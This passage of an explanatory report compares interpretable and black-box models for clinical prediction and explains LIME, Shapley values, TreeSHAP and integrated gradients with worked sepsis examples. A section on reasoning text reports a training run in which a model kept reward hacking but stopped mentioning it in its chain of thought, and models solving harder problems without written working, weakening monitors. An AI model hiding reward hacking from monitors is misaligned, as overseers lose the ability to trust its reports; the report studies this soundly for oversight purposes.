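| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
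| Additive model with pairs (GA²M) | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models did as well as the black boxes on both tasks. Gaps of a hundredth or less may be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that the additive models are better. Logistic regression scored far higher on pneumonia than it had in the 1990s, which suggests that much of the original gap came from how the earlier team had set up the regression.

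The GA²M also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. This time, the researchers could see each pattern on a graph, and a clinician could set the asthma term to zero without changing the rest of the model. Removing asthma from the data before training might have been less safe, because related inputs such as chronic lung disease could then have absorbed its effect.

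The story is one case, and the dangerous model never reached patients. It also shows that a readable model is only useful if somebody with the right knowledge reads it. A data scientist with no medical training might have accepted the asthma rule. Even a clinician could not carefully check all 3,956 curves in the readmission model, although it is still possible to list the few that contributed most to one patient's score.

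### Many models with nearly the same score

Breiman himself supplied the idea behind one of the main arguments for readable models. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear equation that uses five of 30 available inputs, which leaves about 140,000 possible sets. One has the lowest error, but Breiman observed that many others usually come within 1% of it while using different inputs and supporting different interpretations of the data. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

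Researchers now define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose error is close to the best:

R(θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose error L on the data is within θ of the error of the best model, f*, where θ is the extra error the analyst will tolerate, such as one percentage point. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains at least one model that a person can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) proves a version of this. If simple models are spread densely enough through the larger class, and the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a ball of a certain size, then the set must contain at least one simple model.

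The theorem depends on those conditions, and measuring the size of a Rashomon set directly is rarely feasible. The researchers suggest that the set is probably large if several very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same data. The hospital could test this in an afternoon with its own records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a later paper (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), offers a reason to expect a large set in medicine and criminal justice. Outcomes there depend partly on chance and on facts nobody recorded, so complex models have less real structure to exploit and more models reach nearly the same accuracy.

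Even where a good readable model exists, it can be hard to find. Searching for the best short rule list or small tree can take far more computation than training a random forest, and the argument that such models exist does not rule this out.

When many models tie on the test data, as in the Rashomon effect, their scores can't show which will hold up after deployment. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs, varying only the random numbers used in training. The networks performed almost identically on ordinary test images, but their performance varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer who picks among such models by a tiny difference in test score is choosing more or less at random. Choosing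 the most readable one instead would barely lower the test score, and it would at least let the hospital inspect what the model relies on.

### Comparisons on tables of data

Larger comparisons mostly support Rudin for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 public datasets. They tuned all of them extensively, using 68,500 training runs in total, which answers Rudin's complaint about outdated simple models. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This conclusion is about the general pattern, so a black box may still perform better on a particular dataset.

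Medical studies point the same way. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and more complex methods. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the 137 at high risk of bias, the complex methods did better, by an amount that would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of their apparent advantage may therefore have come from flawed testing. However, the estimate of zero is not very precise. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the confidence interval for the complex methods would run from about 0.71 to 0.78, and a real difference of that size would matter to patients.

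Black-box models also continue to improve. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it beat the strongest earlier methods in 2.8 seconds, even when those had been tuned for four hours. Nobody can read how it arrives at a prediction. Its headline scores put the worst method on each dataset at 0 and the best at 1, which makes small differences look large, so they don't measure how many more patients such a model would identify. The results are still a reason to repeat the comparison with additive models from time to time.

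A small loss of accuracy can be serious when the model is used on patients. The hypothetical hospital has about 360 sepsis patients a year, so a readable model with sensitivity one percentage point lower would miss three or four more of them. But accuracy can also fall after testing. The intensive-care model described earlier lost about nine points of sensitivity on later patients, which in this hospital would mean 2.7 extra missed cases a month. The readable model would make up for its lower initial sensitivity if it let staff find and repair one such drop each year about six weeks sooner. None of these comparisons test whether being able to read a model speeds up detection that much.

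The comparisons also assume that additive models, small trees and linear equations are the ones people understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two public-policy settings, measuring whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and how well they felt they understood it. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but supposedly interpretable models were no easier to understand than black boxes accompanied by explanations. Extra information about a model sometimes made people do worse. People can check an interpretable model completely, as the pneumonia researchers did, but a busy reader may still not understand it.

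### Images and language

These results do not carry over to images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The lactate column in a table always contains lactate, but if a patient moves a centimetre to the left during a chest X-ray, almost every pixel value changes while the lungs stay the same. An additive model would have to learn a separate curve for each pixel's brightness, and the curves would be useless for diagnosis and meaningless to a radiologist.

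Neural networks build up features in layers, from edges to shapes to organs. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, writes that a fully explainable image model would need people to design such a hierarchy by hand, usually with help from subject experts. He adds that additive image models lack expressive power and are hard to scale up. Yet he agrees with Rudin that the evidence for a general trade-off is thin, and finds it hard to identify any study that rigorously establishes one, even for images.

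Some researchers have tried a compromise called the concept bottleneck. The network first predicts features that people have named, then computes its answer only from those features. When grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, these might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and a doctor who disagrees about a spur can correct it and see how the grade changes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that such networks graded knee arthritis as accurately as ordinary ones. They were less accurate at identifying bird species, where the best version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The method also requires people to label the concepts in the training images. The step from pixels to concepts remains opaque, so a doctor can see that the model detected a bone spur but not why.

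Language has the same difficulty in a stronger form. "Negative" is good news in a blood culture report but bad news in a description of a patient's mood. A logistic regression on word counts is readable and can sort clinical notes into categories reasonably well. But no readable model can draft a note or carry out the 63-step chart review that the University of California San Diego gave to a language model, so for such work a hospital has no readable model to compare with a black box for accuracy. The technical claim is therefore mostly wrong for tables, unsettled for images, and true in practice for open-ended work with language, at least for now.

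### What developers are rewarded for

If readable models do about as well on tabular data, accuracy doesn't explain why black boxes are popular there. Rudin thinks money is a large part of the reason. A company can sell a secret score for years, but it would struggle to charge for three short rules. It can also profit from the score without suffering the consequences when an individual prediction is wrong. And a good readable model costs more to build because it takes more computation and more of experts' time.

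Researchers' assumptions also influence which kinds of model they develop. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Radin describe a 2018 contest, organised by the credit-scoring company FICO with Google and several universities, in which entrants had to build a black-box model of loan repayment and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, after finding that it came within 1% of the best black box's accuracy, a gap that random sampling could account for. The organisers had assumed when designing the contest that a black box was necessary. Akhtar sees the same assumption in research on images, where he says belief in a trade-off has led researchers to put more effort into post-hoc methods than into interpretable models.

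In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) looked systematically for such priorities in 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the papers line by line, annotated more than 3,500 sentences, and identified 59 values, or qualities that the papers presented as merits. Performance was the most common and appeared in the great majority of papers. Generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty also ranked high, but transparency to users was rare. Only 15% of the papers explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential harms.

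The study is good evidence of what influential researchers present as an achievement, but less direct evidence of what companies that build sepsis models or credit scores value, since their customers and regulators may want other things. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, and highly cited papers on general methods are unlikely to discuss one hospital's needs. The study also doesn't measure how much accuracy or money a developer would give up for a readable model. The claim about incentives is plausible and fits the credit contest well, but it rests mostly on arguments and examples.

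### Reasoning text in language models

Language models complicate the incentive claim, because for a time the pursuit of performance made them easier to read. Developers found that models solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. This text, called chain of thought, is in ordinary language. If a model reviews a patient's chart and concludes that the patient did not have severe sepsis, a doctor can check its reasoning for a misread lactate value, which they couldn't do if the model gave only a yes or no.

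*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and research organisations, calls monitoring a model's chain of thought a unique opportunity for oversight, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. The paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that technical and commercial pressures could prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning this way.

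Reasoning text is useful to a monitor only if it reflects what the model actually does, and training can accidentally weaken that link. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's reasoning text. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The penalty should have discouraged the hacking itself, but because it also applied to the text, the model could avoid it by no longer mentioning the hacking.

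Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

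Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks early in training, without mentioning it in 11 of them. If hacking rose by 26%, there would be 126 hacks by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned, roughly four times as many as before. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. One that read each case carefully would still have found a mention in nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so the text would still have been of some use.

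Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The finding and its size come from one small run that was not part of any production model, and other training methods might have weaker or stronger effects.

In this case the developer was trying to make the model more honest about its work, and lost transparency as a side effect. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Contrary to the simplest version of the incentive claim, this policy gives up a training signal that might improve the model in order to preserve transparency. The choice is less clear for process supervision, which rewards a model for good intermediate steps. The Frontier Model Forum brief notes that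 this method might improve safety but may require training on the reasoning text. Future research could show that developers should use it even if the text becomes less reliable for monitoring.

Greater ability can also make a model's reasoning text less informative, even without any penalty. A model that can solve a problem only by writing out the steps has to include at least part of its real working, but if it can solve the problem without them, the text may be incomplete or irrelevant. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) includes measurements of this shift by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers gave models maths problems to answer with no written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study,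 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Both times are estimates of difficulty, and maths may not be typical of other work. The test also measures what a model can do when it has to answer without written steps, and a model may still write out its real working when it can. Even so, this is the clearest case here of higher performance directly reducing transparency. A trained reviewer might need only a few minutes to decide from a chart whether a patient had severe sepsis. If a model can do work of that length without written steps, a doctor who reads sensible reasoning above its answer can be less sure than before that the answer came from that reasoning.

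## How model-agnostic explanation methods work

A hospital that cannot inspect the internal workings of its sepsis model can usually still send it inputs and see its outputs. Staff could enter a patient's readings, lower the lactate value and see what happens to the risk score. Model-agnostic methods run such tests systematically. Akhtar notes that no other kind of explanation method works when a model's internal workings are inaccessible.

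Some of these methods are local and explain one prediction, such as a patient's score of 60%, while others are global and describe the model's overall behavior, such as how much it relies on lactate across all patients. A feature that hardly matters on average can decide a single case, so a global explanation is a poor guide to one alert. A bedside nurse therefore needs a local explanation, while whoever monitors the model mostly needs global ones.

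The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose sepsis risk depends on two yes-or-no inputs, high lactate (A) and fever (B):

risk = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.20AB

The model predicts a risk of 0.10 for a patient with neither high lactate nor fever, 0.30 with high lactate alone, 0.20 with fever alone and 0.60 with both. Its formula includes an interaction term because the two signs together add 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The prediction to be explained is for a patient with both signs. A model-agnostic explanation method has access only to the four outputs, not the formula.

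### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple equation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in a note, the patches of an image or a patient's readings.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A switched-off word disappears, and a switched-off patch turns grey.
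3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear equation to the weighted outputs, using no more than a chosen number of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

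Here f is the model being explained, and g is a candidate from the class G of simple models. Each z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ records which parts of the input are on or off in that copy. L sums the squared differences between the outputs of f and g, weighted by how close each copy is to the original. Ω penalizes complexity, which in practice excludes any equation with too many terms. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

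The small sepsis model allows only four copies. If each switched-off sign cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the best-fitting equation is −0.028 + 0.36A + 0.26B. The equation gives 0.592 for the patient with both signs, close to the true 0.60. It gives a negative risk for a patient with neither sign, which is impossible, but LIME is designed to be accurate only near the case it explains.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation for one message highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model had learned from message headers, which have nothing to do with religion, and no one could have detected this from the accuracy score.

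"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two ways the method can fail. First, if the model is highly nonlinear even for inputs close to the case being explained, no linear equation will fit its output well, although LIME can measure and report the quality of the fit. Second, the parts of the input chosen for the explanation may be unable to express the reason for an output. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can show.

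### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an explanation method that divides a model's output among its input features. SHAP is based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Shapley's method adds the members one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in earnings. Because this credit depends on who has already joined, the method averages it over every possible order.

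For the small sepsis model, the baseline is a patient with neither sign, and there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to fever |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lactate joins first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Fever joins first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The method attributes 0.30 to lactate and 0.20 to fever, which together make up the full 0.50 rise from the baseline risk of 0.10 to the patient's risk of 0.60.

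With more features, it is easier to sum over subsets than over orders. If F is the set of all M features and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change from adding i to S.

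*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) includes a proof that this is the only formula with the following four properties. The attributions add up to the total change in output (efficiency). Two features with identical effects get equal credit (symmetry), and a feature that never changes v gets none (dummy). If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs (linearity).

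Lundberg and Lee used a different set of conditions, built around consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's attribution must not fall. They also claimed that symmetry was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample, in which a model multiplies three yes-or-no features and the attribution method always adds them in the same order. The third feature gets all the credit, although the three are interchangeable, and the method still meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives a full proof with symmetry restored.

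None of the properties ensures that the explanation shows the interaction. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove a general result that implies Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. Lactate's 0.30 is its own 0.20 plus half of the shared 0.20, and fever's 0.20 is its own 0.10 plus the other half. A model without any interaction, 0.10 + 0.30A + 0.20B, would produce the same explanation for this patient. If the fever went away, the original model's score would fall to 0.30, while the second model's would fall only to 0.40.

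Shapley values can hide interactions between features. In an example from Lundberg and Lee's experiments, a sickness score is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom gets a Shapley value of +1. These values don't show that adding the second symptom lowers the score by 3.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs the model's output for every subset of features, and there are 2ᴹ of them. Twenty features have about a million subsets and 30 have about a billion. Lundberg and Lee's way round this, KernelSHAP, is to fit a linear equation to a sample of subsets, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A subset of k features gets the weight

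π(k) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With 20 features, a subset of one has a weight of 0.05 and a subset of ten has a weight of about one millionth. Very small and very large subsets count most. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the equation to match the model exactly at both.

In the sepsis example, lactate alone raises the risk by 0.20 and fever alone by 0.10. Together, these fall 0.20 short of the total rise of 0.50 that the equation has to account for. The two single-feature subsets have equal weight, so splitting the shortfall evenly gives the smallest squared error, and the result is again 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for fever.

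When there are few features, the software goes through all the subsets, as *RelShap* (2026) explains. Otherwise it samples them at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different answers. An easy improvement is to pair every sampled subset with its complement, the features it leaves out. Practitioners already knew that this worked well, and Fumagalli and colleagues explained why by proving that pairing gives the same estimates as fitting an equation that also includes every interaction between two features.

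### Counterfactuals, partial dependence and permutation importance

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. Suppose the small sepsis model triggers an alert at a risk of 0.40 or more. With a normal lactate, the patient's risk would be 0.20, and without the fever it would be 0.30. Either change alone would cancel the alert, so there are two equally short explanations. Some tools, such as DiCE, look for several different counterfactuals instead of picking one.

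This form suits people who want to know what they could do differently, such as refused loan applicants. But which change counts as smallest depends on how the method compares changes in different units, such as a degree of temperature and a unit of lactate. Sovrano and colleagues add that these methods depend on assumptions about which features can change independently. For example, an applicant can't gain five years of work experience without also getting five years older.

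Partial dependence shows how a model's average score across a dataset changes as one feature changes. The software sets lactate to one value for every patient, averages the scores, and repeats this for other values. If 30% of patients in the dataset have a fever, the average score in the small model is 0.13 with normal lactate and 0.39 with high lactate, a difference of 0.26. No actual patient's score changes by that amount, because high lactate adds 0.40 for patients with a fever and 0.20 for everyone else. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws a separate line for each patient, which makes the interaction between lactate and fever visible. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) point out in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* that opposite effects can cancel in a partial dependence plot. If a drug raises the score for half the patients and lowers it equally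 for the other half, the average line is flat.

Permutation importance, which Breiman developed for random forests, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The software measures the model's error on a set of patients, shuffles the lactate column so that each patient gets someone else's value, and measures the error again. The increase in error is lactate's importance. Unlike the other methods here, this one can't be used until labels are available. A hospital could instead measure how much shuffling changes the model's scores, but that would not measure the effect on accuracy.

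### Choices that change the answer

The proof that Shapley values are unique assumes a value function v, which someone has to define. A model that expects a lactate value can't run without one, so the definition must specify how to calculate an output when lactate is left out. Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways researchers have done this, and argue that because these methods produce different Shapley values, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" for explanations.

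The simplest way to handle absent features is to replace their values with those of a baseline patient. The attributions then depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline patient has high lactate but no fever, as might be typical in intensive care, the example patient's lactate gets 0 and the fever gets 0.30. Sundararajan and Najmi see this dependence as useful flexibility. A bank could give the baseline the same age as a refused applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant might change.

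A poorly chosen baseline can produce meaningless attributions. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe a linear model with an all-zeros baseline. The attribution for a person's sex changes from 0 to −10 when the 0/1 coding of sex is reversed, although the model and the person are the same.

Many tools avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over many patients. They can fill in absent features from patients in general (marginal Shapley values) or only from patients who resemble this one on the features that are present (conditional Shapley values). The two approaches agree when features are independent, but medical readings rarely are. Suppose a model uses only lactate, predicting a risk of 0.50 when it is high and 0.10 otherwise. High lactate and fever always occur together, in 20% of patients, so the average risk is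 0.18. For a patient with both signs, marginal values assign the whole difference of 0.32 to lactate. Conditional values assign 0.16 to each sign, even though the model ignores fever, because fever implies high lactate.

The same effect occurs in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but conditional values still gave credit to the other seven. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Body mass index still ranked as important under conditional values because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. An auditor who relies on conditional values to check whether a model uses ethnicity could therefore wrongly conclude that it does. But the auditor might want conditional values to find out whether postcode is acting as a substitute for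 ethnicity.

Marginal values, by contrast, test the model on combinations that don't occur, such as high lactate without fever in the last example, where the model's output may be arbitrary. Partial dependence and permutation importance share this problem. To plot partial dependence on age, the software might set everyone's age to 90, including that of pregnant women. Permutation importance can also understate features that overlap. If a model uses two readings that carry much the same information, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so each looks less important than the two are together.

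For a hospital that wants to know what its model responds to, marginal values are usually the better choice. They are also easier to compute, because conditional values require an estimate of how every feature depends on the others. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, but to make KernelSHAP practical they assumed that features were independent, which makes its values marginal. Readers therefore need to know which kind of SHAP values a report uses.

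A feature's share of the credit also depends on which output is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that explanations of a probability, its log-odds and the final decision can rank different features first. In the small sepsis model, lactate gets 60% of the credit for the patient's raised risk. If the hospital instead explains the alert, with a threshold of 0.25, lactate gets all the credit, because high lactate always triggers an alert and fever alone never does. At a threshold of 0.40, an alert requires both signs, so each gets half.

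LIME's width σ is a similar choice. With a very large σ, the four copies count equally and the coefficients are 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for fever. With a very small σ, the coefficients approach 0.40 and 0.30. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing such settings by rule of thumb.

Random sampling also adds noise. Chen and colleagues found that adding 100 irrelevant features to a small dataset made sampled Shapley values converge more slowly. More samples reduce the noise, but a hospital that compares lactate's average attribution in March and April should first check how much that average varies between two runs on the same patients.

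Because attribution methods involve so many choices, they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. Impossibility theorems suggest that better engineering will not remove all such disagreements. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attributions state the baseline, the way of filling in absent features and the other assumptions behind them. A hospital could require its vendor to disclose the same information.

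### The cost in model calls

The model has to run once for each altered copy of a patient. The figures below assume a model with 20 features, 5,000 copies for LIME, and 100 background patients to fill in absent features for Shapley values. They also assume that KernelSHAP samples 2,000 subsets of features, that the global methods use 1,000 patients, and that partial dependence tries ten values of each feature.

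| Method | What it covers | Model calls |
|---|---|---:|
| LIME | One prediction | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | One prediction | About 105 million |
| KernelSHAP | One prediction | 200,000 |
| Counterfactual | One prediction | Depends on the search |
| Partial dependence | Whole model | 10,000 per feature |
| Permutation importance | Whole model | 1,000 per feature and shuffle, plus 1,000 once |

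The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction from an image network took around ten minutes.

At the hypothetical hospital, the model flags 120 patients a month, including false alarms. Explaining one alert for each with KernelSHAP would take 24 million calls, which is manageable for a small model on the hospital's own computers. If patients stay four days on average, the model produces 96,000 hourly scores a month, and explaining all of them would take about 19 billion calls. If a vendor charges for each call or limits the number of calls, even the smaller job could be impractical. To track averages, the hospital would only need to explain a random sample of scores. If the model consists of decision trees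 and the vendor grants access to them, TreeSHAP can compute exact marginal values with far less computation.

### What queries can and cannot reveal

All of these methods show how a model's output depends on its input in the cases they try. That was enough to expose the flaw in the newsgroup classifier, but the methods can miss rare behavior. If a model behaves strangely only for one unusual combination of readings, a few thousand randomly altered copies of an input may not include that combination.

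The methods do not show what causes illness. Chen and colleagues explain that marginal Shapley values describe interventions on a model's inputs, not on the things those inputs measure. In the small sepsis model, a normal temperature would cut the patient's score from 0.60 to 0.30, but paracetamol might produce that temperature without treating the infection. An attribution for the pneumonia network might have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that intensive care was the reason.

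Queries also do not reveal how a model reaches its output. Two models that give the same output for every possible input will get the same Shapley values, even if one looks up its answers in a table and the other calculates them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs, from mechanistic ones, which examine a model's internal parts. A developer repairing a fault may need to know which part of the network produces it, and that requires access to the network's internals.

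Galinkin (2022) warns in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that a model's owner can deliberately mislead an auditor who relies on explanations built only from queries to the model.

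## How methods built for one kind of model or one task work

If a vendor lets the hospital examine the inside of its sepsis model, staff can use model-specific methods as well as queries. These methods rely on how one kind of model works, using, for example, the branches of a decision tree or the gradients of a neural network. A gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes as one of its inputs or internal values changes.

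A method can be task-specific without being model-specific, though people often confuse the two. The access a method needs determines whether it is model-specific, and the output it explains determines whether it is task-specific. General-purpose methods explain a single number, such as a risk score, while task-specific methods explain a more complicated output, such as the box that an object detector draws around a car. D-RISE is task-specific because it explains such boxes, but it is model-agnostic because it only hides parts of the image and records how the boxes change.

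| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic (inputs and outputs only) | LIME, KernelSHAP | D-RISE (boxes around objects), SurvSHAP(t) (survival curves) |
| Model-specific (needs internals) | TreeSHAP (decision trees), integrated gradients (neural networks), Grad-CAM (convolutional image networks) | GNNExplainer (graph networks), gradient methods adapted to one object detector |

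The labels "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" don't reliably show what access to a model an explanation method needs, so a hospital should ask exactly what access a tool requires. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of clinical systems. Its abstract says that over 80% used model-agnostic approaches "such as SHAP and Grad-CAM", but its taxonomy lists Grad-CAM as model-specific. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show how many studies used methods that would work on a sealed commercial model. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) calls GNNExplainer model-agnostic because it works on any graph neural network, although it doesn't work on other kinds of model. Galinkin points out that SHAP has both model-agnostic and model-specific versions.

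### TreeSHAP

A random forest or boosted model can contain hundreds of decision trees, too many to read. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presented TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees. At each split, the algorithm follows the patient's branch if the feature is present; otherwise it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training patients who took it.

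Repeating this for every subset of features would still take exponentially long. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once and tracks the share of subsets of each size that would reach each branch. Its running time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and D is the greatest depth. The direct calculation grows with TLM × 2ᴹ for M features. For 1,000 trees of depth four with 16 leaves each, and 20 features, TreeSHAP takes about 256,000 steps instead of 336 billion, ignoring constant factors. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) gives an algorithm whose running time grows with TLD.

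TreeSHAP's speed makes richer explanations practical, such as interactions between pairs of features. For a dataset on chronic kidney disease, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that model-agnostic methods would need almost two days of processor time for ordinary attributions and over three years for these interactions. In the small sepsis model, interaction values would show the joint effect of lactate and fever, which ordinary Shapley values do not show separately. TreeSHAP also avoids KernelSHAP's sampling noise.

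An exact calculation still depends on what it means for a feature to be "absent". Sarpong and Commey distinguish path-dependent TreeSHAP, which uses the branch weights described above, from interventional TreeSHAP, which computes marginal Shapley values using a set of reference patients. The two methods give different values when features are correlated.

Suppose a single tree reproduces the small sepsis model. Of its 100 training patients, 15 had both high lactate and fever, 5 had only high lactate, 15 had only fever and 65 had neither. The average prediction is 0.20, so an explanation for a patient with both signs, whose predicted risk is 0.60, has to account for a rise of 0.40.

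| Version of TreeSHAP | Lactate | Fever |
|---|---:|---:|
| Path-dependent, tree splits on lactate first | 0.3225 | 0.0775 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on fever first | 0.195 | 0.205 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.255 | 0.145 |

Both trees give every patient the same score, yet the path-dependent attributions differ greatly. When lactate is absent, the lactate-first tree gives the high-lactate branch a weight of 20%, its share of all training patients. In the fever-first tree, the lactate split applies only to patients with fever, half of whom had high lactate, so the weight is 50%. If the vendor retrained the model and the trees split in a different order, lactate's average attribution could drop sharply without any change in the predictions. For monitoring, the interventional version with a fixed set of reference patients is safer. It takes longer because the algorithm repeats its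 work for each reference patient, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200.

### Integrated gradients

Neural networks have no branches to follow, but software can calculate their gradients quickly. Using an input's gradient as its attribution, alone or multiplied by the input's value, fails where the network's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. A sepsis model could behave this way for a patient whose lactate is so high that a small increase wouldn't change the model's output.

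Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, the software takes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line and averages. The attributions have a property called completeness:

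Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

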